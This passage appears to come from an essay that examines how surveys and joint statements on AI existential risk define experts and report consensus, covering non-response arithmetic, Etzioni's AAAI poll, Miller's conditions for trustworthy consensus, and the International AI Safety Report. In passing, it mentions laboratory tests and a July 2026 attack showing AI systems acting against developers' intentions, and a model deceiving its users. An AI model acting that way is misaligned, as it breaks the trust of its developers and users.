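| Playtech, on Cybernews | Researchers, October 2026 | Expect an extremely negative effect | 103 | None | None (9.7% of people) | No: not a probability |

Only the two most recent surveys of AI authors come close to measuring the same thing in the same kind of people. A journalist who compares the other figures to show that one group is more worried than another is also comparing answers to different questions.

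### The nine in ten who did not reply

Even the most comparable figures describe only the people who answered. About 10% of those invited replied to AI Impacts' 2024 survey, and 51% of the people who answered the risk question gave at least 10%. Taking those rounded figures, the share of everyone invited who definitely hold that view is:

10% × 51% = 5.1%

The other 90% are unknown. If none of them would have given 10% or more, the true share is 5.1%. If all of them would have, it is:

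5.1% + 90% = 95.1%

Without further assumptions, the share could be anywhere in between. The mean was 18.2% among those who answered, but across everyone invited it could also be anywhere from 1.8% to 91.8%.

Nobody believes either extreme, but smaller differences between the silent researchers and the respondents could still change the result. If the silent researchers were half as likely as the respondents to give at least 10%, the overall share would be about 28%. The median of 10% would change much more easily, because only 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If 49% of the silent researchers would have done so, the overall share would be 49.2%, and the median would fall below 10%, quite possibly to 5%, the next popular round number.

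The same arithmetic gives a wider range for the UCL survey. About 126 of the 99,516 people invited named existential risk, so the true share could be anything from 0.1% to 96%, depending on how those who didn't respond would have answered. A critic who dismisses AI Impacts' 10% median because of the response rate can't then rely on the UCL survey's 3%.

Judging the effect of non-response requires knowing why people did not respond, and Scientific American gives some examples from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Dietterich read the questions and declined because he thought they came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, did not respond because she generally ignores emails from strangers who want her to do more work. Her reason was unrelated to catastrophe, though she suspects that such surveys attract junior researchers and people who are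 keen to be heard. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, complaining that the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. Whether someone responded therefore does not always show what they thought of the survey.

Three anecdotes can't show how common each reason is. AI Impacts' informal poll of people who had declined drew only 12 answers. Two respondents mentioned consequences they wanted to prevent, such as "long-term" risks drawing attention away from other problems. AI Impacts' other checks, especially the finding that the median was the same among people who had hardly thought about the subject, make a huge bias unlikely, but they can't rule out the small one that would move a median from 10% to 5%.

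AI Impacts suggests a better test, which is to pay some people much more than $50. Suppose the usual payment brings in 10% of researchers, of whom 51% give at least 10%. A randomly chosen group gets $500 each, 40% of them reply, and the share falls to 35%. If everyone who would answer for $50 would also answer for $500, the extra 30% can be worked out:

(40 × 35% − 10 × 51%) / 30 ≈ 30%

The people who needed more money would then be clearly less worried than the volunteers, and the organisers would know roughly by how much. The possible range for everyone invited would also shrink, though it would still be wide, at 14% to 74%. The true figure would be near either end only if the 60% who didn't respond were very unusual.

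### Mixing specialists with AI authors

Someone who can't choose between specialists and AI authors might decide to count both, but then has to choose how much weight each group gets. Take the 59 summit guests, with their mean of 34%, and AI Impacts' 1,489 respondents from 2024, with theirs of 18.2%. Counting every person equally gives:

(59 × 34 + 1,489 × 18.2) / 1,548 ≈ 18.8%

The specialists raise the average by only 0.6 points, because they are less than 4% of the combined sample. Counting the two groups equally gives:

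(34 + 18.2) / 2 = 26.1%

Both choices sound fair. Counting every researcher equally lets the larger group decide almost the whole result, and the AI authors are more numerous here partly because AI Impacts sent so many invitations. Counting the groups equally preserves the specialists' influence, but gives each specialist as much weight as 25 AI authors. Someone who thinks the specialists know far more about the danger might defend that weighting, but someone who thinks worry brought them into the field would not.

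Neither average is really a risk estimate, because the two groups answered different questions. Comparing the groups properly would require asking both the same question in the same month, as Müller and Bostrom nearly did with theirs.

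## How both sides shift the definition of expert, and when a consensus is manufactured

A writer who cites experts can rely on one group in one argument and another group in the next without saying how much weight she gives each, and few readers will compare the two arguments. Sometimes the group stays the same and the question changes instead, as happened in a public quarrel in 2016.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

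In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main learned society for AI. Fellows are among the most senior people in the field and have usually made important contributions for at least ten years. The AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 of them on Etzioni's behalf. It contained one question, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when the Fellows thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty replied (41%).

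| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

That September, Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He argued that anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon. On that reasoning, the 92.5% who chose one of the last two answers saw no threat worth worrying about.

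Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked about timing, not danger. Russell had taken part in the poll himself and chosen "more than 25 years". By Etzioni's logic, this meant that Russell did not consider superintelligence a threat, although he was one of the best-known people to warn about it. Nor would Bostrom have counted as worried, since he thought that researchers' median dates made too little allowance for a late arrival. Dafoe and Russell added that the same logic would let governments ignore climate change.

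Etzioni's critics were right that his survey asked when the Fellows expected superintelligence, not whether they saw it as a threat. The 20 Fellows who answered "never" presumably didn't fear it. The other 60 gave a date, but they could have held any opinion about what would happen afterwards. The share of respondents who saw superintelligence as a threat could therefore have been anything from 0% to 75%. Etzioni may well have believed his headline, but the consensus it reported was manufactured, because the agreement came from what he asked.

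Dafoe and Russell also cited Müller and Bostrom's survey as evidence that experts were worried. More than half of the most cited AI researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". But only 29 of those researchers replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people, and an outcome can be bad on balance without being an existential catastrophe. The group's mean estimate for existential catastrophe alone was 8%.

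Etzioni's definition of an expert was better than his survey question. Becoming a Fellow doesn't require a particular opinion about AI risk, and outsiders can check the list. But the ten-year standard excluded most people who had entered the field during the deep learning boom, which began around 2012. According to Dafoe and Russell, Etzioni criticised Bostrom for relying on surveys of researchers' opinions and then ran one himself. He may have objected to the mixture of groups rather than to surveys as such. If so, polling more senior people was a reasonable response.

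FHI, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, reported that the two surveys' results were similar. It also described Dafoe as one of its research associates, which his byline in the magazine did not mention. Readers might have liked to know that, but the wording of Etzioni's question is enough to establish the main point, regardless of who makes it.

Etzioni responded in November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still described his poll as unique data on the risk of AI.

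### When researchers' opinions count

Other writers keep the question the same but change whether AI researchers count as experts on it. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy treats practitioners' signatures as evidence of consensus but says that established researchers who doubt the risk are the wrong experts. The signatures are weaker evidence than he suggests, because one of the letters he cites is about autonomous weapons, which a researcher can oppose without expecting AI to cause extinction.

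Yampolskiy treats a 2009 AAAI panel differently. Its members considered the fear that people might lose control of AI, and on the whole they were sceptical. He cites the panel immediately after introducing the term "AI Risk Deniers", and later suggests "de-biasing" its advice on public outreach. He does not object to who sat on it. If the same people had called for urgent safety work, he would presumably have listed their report beside the open letters.

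Yampolskiy's argument is partly legitimate. He can tell sceptics, without contradicting himself, that most researchers aren't on their side and that it wouldn't matter if they were. Lawyers often argue this way. But the second point also applies to the long lists of names he cites, which can't make a claim true either.

*AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, responds to the writer Ramez Naam's list of sceptical researchers with a counter-list, and states its selection rule openly. Each person on it had to be a highly cited professor or a respected industry scientist, work in AI, and have made several strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term singularity. An equally eminent researcher who thought both ideas were nonsense would have been left out. The list can therefore refute the claim that no serious researcher is worried, but it can't show how many are.

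Critics of AI risk also shift the definition of expert. The 2009 panel's summary contrasted its "panel of experts" with "futurists and science-fiction authors", which put people worried about AI outside the field. But Dafoe and Russell's list of people who had pointed to the risk includes insiders such as Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky.

In 2017 Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin argued that the probability of a "singularity" was exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future, and that most researchers at the forefront of AI agreed. Yampolskiy quotes the passage as an example of a bad argument. As with Etzioni's poll, the claim about researchers could be true and still reveal little about danger, because someone who expects no singularity soon may expect a catastrophe later, or one that doesn't require a singularity.

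O'Donovan and colleagues have the opposite problem. They object when AI Impacts treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future, but they speak well of a survey of AAAI members in which 76% of respondents said that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, which is also a prediction. They then use the finding that 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk to correct the safety field. They conclude that policymakers should work on dangers that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones.

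They have a partial defence. Researchers know more about scaling, which is part of their work, than about extinction. The 3% can also correct the false impression that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, without assuming that they can see the future. But it can't rebut the claim that extinction is likely, because that would require the foresight that O'Donovan and colleagues deny that researchers have.

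Dubhashi and Lappin claimed a majority, and nine years later O'Donovan and colleagues questioned researchers' foresight. It would be unfair to treat them as one critic who appealed to the majority until surveys went against him. The same applies to the worried side, where AI Impacts surveys sceptics and believers under one rule and isn't responsible for Yampolskiy's categories. An inconsistency also doesn't reveal a motive, because people often look harder for flaws in a result they dislike and can do so without noticing.

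### Miller's conditions for trusting a consensus

Even if everyone settled on one definition of an expert, and most of the people who met it agreed about AI risk, their agreement might not be based on knowledge. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that a consensus is good evidence when knowledge is the best explanation for it. The other explanations are that people were right by luck, were deceived by a shared bias or misleading evidence, or agreed for practical reasons such as winning money or status. Miller proposes three conditions, each a matter of degree, that together make these explanations unlikely: shared standards, converging evidence and social diversity.

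People have shared standards, in his sense, when they use the same rules of evidence, the same formal methods and the same basic picture of what they are studying. Otherwise they may agree only in words. He cites a 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, where delegates from many countries endorsed a document partly because each could interpret terms such as "women's empowerment" differently. People who agree that AI safety matters may likewise mean different things by "AI safety".

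People can share standards without agreeing about everything. Physicists still dispute what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they calculate with the same mathematics, so they can agree on what an experiment should show. AI researchers share mathematics for training a model, but they have no comparable method for deciding whether a trained model has goals, let alone whether it would pursue them against human resistance.

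Miller also takes up what the philosopher Steve Fuller calls "accidental" consensus, in which people arrive at the same belief separately, each for their own reasons. Fuller's standard example is agreement among a random group of survey respondents, who may not understand the question in the same way and might answer differently if the pollster rephrased it. Miller agrees that accidental consensus can't by itself indicate knowledge. Even if every AI author had given a risk estimate of 5%, the matching numbers alone would not show that the field had reached a conclusion together. A survey can still detect a conclusion that researchers had already reached through shared work.

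The evidence behind a consensus should also come from different methods, and all the available evidence should seem to support the same conclusion, with nothing inconvenient ignored or suppressed. Miller calls this apparent consilience. He uses the history of stomach ulcers to show that agreement among people with different interests isn't enough. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors wrongly agreed that excess acid caused ulcers. An eminent scientist appeared to have refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, and physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies profited from selling antacids to patients who never recovered but whom antibiotics would have cured. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to make his case, and he later shared a Nobel Prize.

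Similar coincidences could lead people to agree that AI is dangerous or that it is safe. For example, a company that wants investors, a campaigner who needs donations and a frightened engineer could all call AI extremely dangerous without knowing how large the risk is.

Only some claims about AI risk meet this condition. Laboratory tests and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face are different kinds of evidence, and both show that AI systems can act in ways their developers didn't intend. Neither shows whether such behaviour would lead to extinction, so experts still depend on arguments and analogies for that claim.

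Miller's last condition is that people with different backgrounds and interests share the view. He imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by several kinds of study with no obvious flaws. Then a reader discovers that tobacco companies paid for all the studies, directly or indirectly. Knowledge is no longer the best explanation for the agreement, even though the studies haven't changed. Diversity also guards against biases that nobody has thought of, just as random assignment in a drug trial balances differences between patients that the doctors didn't measure.

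Safety specialists who have the same funders and read the same books meet this condition poorly, and so would a panel of AI executives. Agreement among safety specialists, their academic critics and people outside the United States and Europe would count for more than a larger number of signatures from any one of these groups.

Miller doesn't demand unanimity. Suppose 100 researchers each have a 95% chance of accepting a claim, and they decide independently. The chance that all of them accept it is:

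0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

The chance that at least 90 do is about 98.9%. One eminent dissenter is therefore weak evidence against a consensus. A claim that fails Miller's conditions can still be true, but the reader can no longer treat expert agreement as a reason to believe it and has to look at the experts' arguments.

### How joint statements hide disagreement

Much of the public evidence on AI risk consists of joint statements, so it matters whether experts agree for practical reasons. Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) examines a group of geneticists who had to decide on the maximum acceptable dose of radiation for a report that the National Academy of Sciences published in 1956. According to Miller's summary of the case, the report hid major disagreements about which doses were safe. The geneticists feared that if they looked divided, physicists would claim the subject for themselves,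 and they believed that the public couldn't cope well with scientific uncertainty.

The first of these reasons is boundary-work in Gieryn's sense. A united front kept the physicists out.

The geneticists had "jointly accepted" a position. Miller, following the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, explains that members of a group do this when they commit to a view as a body, whether or not each of them believes it. They then defend it when they speak for the group, much as cabinet ministers do. An outsider who reads the group's statement learns what its members were willing to defend, but may not learn what any of them thinks.

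The blog post *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes Beatty's account of why experts might hide their disagreements. They may think the public needs to hear one voice, and so hide their differences as parents do from a child. They may also fear that open disagreement will make people doubt their competence. Experts who can't point to a good record on earlier public questions have more reason to play down their disputes, because they lack that other way to keep people's trust.

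The post asks whether readers may infer that experts who hide their disagreements have a poor record. That inference seems hasty, since the geneticists could have known a great deal about heredity and still worried about physicists. But the temptation to draw it is relevant to AI, because nobody has a record of judging extinction risks.

So far, the people who sign statements on AI risk have been fairly open about their differences. Hinton, Amodei and others give quite different estimates of the risk when asked. The format of the statements hides these differences, because a single sentence that everyone can sign has no room for individual estimates. A newspaper that counts the signatures then reports the agreement and leaves out the disagreement.

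*Should We Aim for Consensus?* suggests judging joint statements by the quality of the deliberation behind them, because that is what gives a conclusion authority. Deliberation improves when a minority is too strong to dismiss. The paper argues that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists, and that demanding unanimity harms both their discussions and their openness with the public. Scientists could instead agree that a conclusion came out of a fair process, even if some of them don't believe it. Other philosophers propose that research groups publish a minority report alongside the majority's.

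### The comparison with climate science

Yampolskiy adapts his definition of "AI risk denial" from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial, which he credits in a footnote. His version refers to unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". The comparison is useful because researchers have measured the climate consensus and its opponents have tried to measure it differently.

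In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, a short survey of Earth scientists. They invited 10,257 people and received 3,146 replies. One question was whether human activity is a significant contributing factor in changing mean global temperatures. Overall, 82% said yes. Among economic geologists, who study ores and fuels, 47% said yes. Among climatologists who published mostly on climate change, 97% did, or 75 of 77.

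The famous 97% figure comes from a small group, and the question was mild enough that someone who expects the warming to be harmless could still answer yes. But agreement was clearly much higher among the people who studied the subject most closely.

The Oregon Petition gives the opposite impression. It denies that there is convincing evidence that greenhouse gases will cause catastrophic heating, and more than 31,000 Americans have signed it since the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine began circulating it in 1998. Signatories needed only a bachelor's degree in a scientific subject, and the organisers list just 39 of them under climatology. If ten million Americans held a suitable degree, the signatories would be about 0.3% of those eligible.

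A large number of scientifically trained people can reject a conclusion that nearly all specialists accept. Anyone who dismisses the Oregon Petition for this reason should apply the same standard to long lists of names on AI risk, including lists they agree with.

Agreement among AI experts also seems to rise with specialisation, at least in that safety specialists usually give higher risk estimates than AI authors do. But this depends on who counts as a specialist. A student can go into climatology to study monsoons or ice ages and have no opinion about global warming. Doran and Zimmerman counted people by the subject of their papers, and the two climatologists who didn't answer yes still qualified. Their rule isn't perfect, since people who think warming is trivial may choose to write about something else. But climatology has plenty of work for people who aren't worried, far more than AI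 safety does.

Climatologists also study the subject they disagree about. Thermometers, satellites, ocean measurements and the physics of carbon dioxide give separate evidence of warming and its cause, which is what Miller means by converging evidence. The climatologists' agreement was a by-product of this work, and the survey only recorded it.

Deciding who is an expert on AI risk would require a standard that sceptics and believers could both meet. One candidate is skill in experiments. An organiser could count everyone who has published a test of how AI systems fail, including people whose tests found nothing wrong. This would admit sceptics who do the work, though most people who choose to do it may still be worried about AI risk.

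Another test could use Collins and Evans's idea of interactional expertise. Each sceptic would write the best case for worrying about AI, and each safety specialist would write the best case against. Judges from the opposite camp would then try to tell these from sincere arguments. Fooling the judges would answer the accusation that a sceptic hasn't read the literature, or that a specialist never engages with views from outside the field. Records on short-term forecasts could supplement either test.

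None of the surveys of AI risk described so far selected people in these ways. Even a good test would show only that someone understands AI systems or the arguments about them. No current test measures skill in judging the later steps to extinction, so AI risk has no full equivalent of the active climatologists.

### The International AI Safety Report

A committee can try to include both camps instead of testing anyone's expertise. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the most ambitious attempt. Governments requested it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and over 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026.

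More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the report's Expert Advisory Panel. The countries named include China, India, Kenya and Britain but not the United States, where most of the frontier AI companies are based. The panel gives only technical feedback. A team of over 30 writers, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, decides what the report contains. The account of the process covers the panel's nominations but not how the writers and the 24 senior advisers were chosen or what qualified them.

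The choice of advisers and writers looks fairly balanced. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks that risk estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. The writers include Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor. Thomas Dietterich is also an adviser, although he had refused to take AI Impacts' survey, so evidently some people who won't answer a questionnaire will agree to criticise a draft.

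Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed the draft, as did groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and Mozilla. The AI Now Institute and DAIR, two of the safety field's most prominent critics, are not listed as reviewers. They may have declined an invitation or never received one.

The new edition also narrows its subject to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, whereas the previous one also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio writes that the change followed extensive consultation, and the writers point to a United Nations panel that will assess broader concerns. There are good practical reasons for a narrower report, but a focus on frontier AI makes the people who study it the natural experts and makes researchers who study discrimination less relevant.

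By Miller's standards, the group does well on social diversity. It includes economists, engineers and policy scholars from several continents, and people who publicly disagree about the largest risks. Its members have agreed on definitions of terms such as "general-purpose AI", but this doesn't mean they share rules of evidence.

The evidence varies by risk. The writers separate risks that have already caused documented harm from more uncertain ones that could be severe. People already use AI for scams and fraud, and a finding like this is more credible when Hinton and Narayanan have both had the chance to object. Some of the evidence on cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own security analyses. These companies have a stake in the results, so outside confirmation would help.

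A disclaimer states that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, the individual writers and advisers, or the governments that supported it. It would therefore be wrong to write that more than 100 experts from 30 countries endorse each conclusion. This arrangement is more honest than the geneticists' in 1956, because nobody has to pretend to believe the result.

The writers report a range for the pace of progress instead of a compromise. They consider it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow or stop, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically. Narayanan and Hinton could both accept that statement, but it is so broad that accepting it would commit them to very little.

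The process could still mask some disagreement. The writers consider reviewers' comments and use them "where appropriate", but they describe no step at which a dissatisfied adviser can publish a dissent. Readers can see that Dietterich advised the writers, but not whether they took his advice. In his personal essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio describes "pronounced disagreements among top AI researchers" about existential risk and asks how rational colleagues with similar values can differ so strongly. If each senior adviser signed a short statement giving the conclusion they most doubt, readers could see where those disagreements lie.

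### Checks for a claim that "experts agree"

A reader who meets such a claim in a headline can usually check most of the following in a few minutes.

- What exactly did the experts say yes to? Etzioni's Fellows gave a date, and the climatologists agreed that people contribute to warming. If the headline mentions a danger, the question should have mentioned it too.
- Could someone who disagrees have qualified? An AAAI Fellow can hold any opinion about AI risk. A researcher who dismissed both extreme risk and a near-term singularity couldn't get onto the Slate Star Codex list.
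- How many people had the chance to answer or sign, and how many did? Without both numbers, a large total shows little.
- Are the experts really separate witnesses? Twenty people who rely on the same forecast, or whose salaries come from the same place, may add little to the first one.
- Does their expertise cover the whole claim? Someone who can show that a model deceives its users hasn't shown how governments would respond.
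- Did the people who disagreed get to explain why? A statement with a minority report gives readers more to work with than one without.

The best test of a definition of "expert" is whether its author would keep it if the result had gone the other way. If most of the Fellows had answered "in the next 10 years", Etzioni would have had to report that experts saw superintelligence as a threat, or object, as Dafoe and Russell did, that a forecast of when it will arrive doesn't show whether it is dangerous. If thousands of practitioners had signed a letter calling safety research a waste of money, Yampolskiy would probably have replied that facts aren't decided by vote. And if 40% of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues had said existential risk worried them most, the team would have had to decide whether people without privileged access to the future should influence policy after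 all.

Nobody can be sure how another person would have reacted to a different result. Authors can remove this doubt by publishing their definition of an expert, and their question, before they collect answers. AI Impacts already comes close, because it chooses its conferences and journals before anyone replies. It should also commit in advance to the figure it will report in the summary, since the mean and the median of the same answers can lead to very different headlines.
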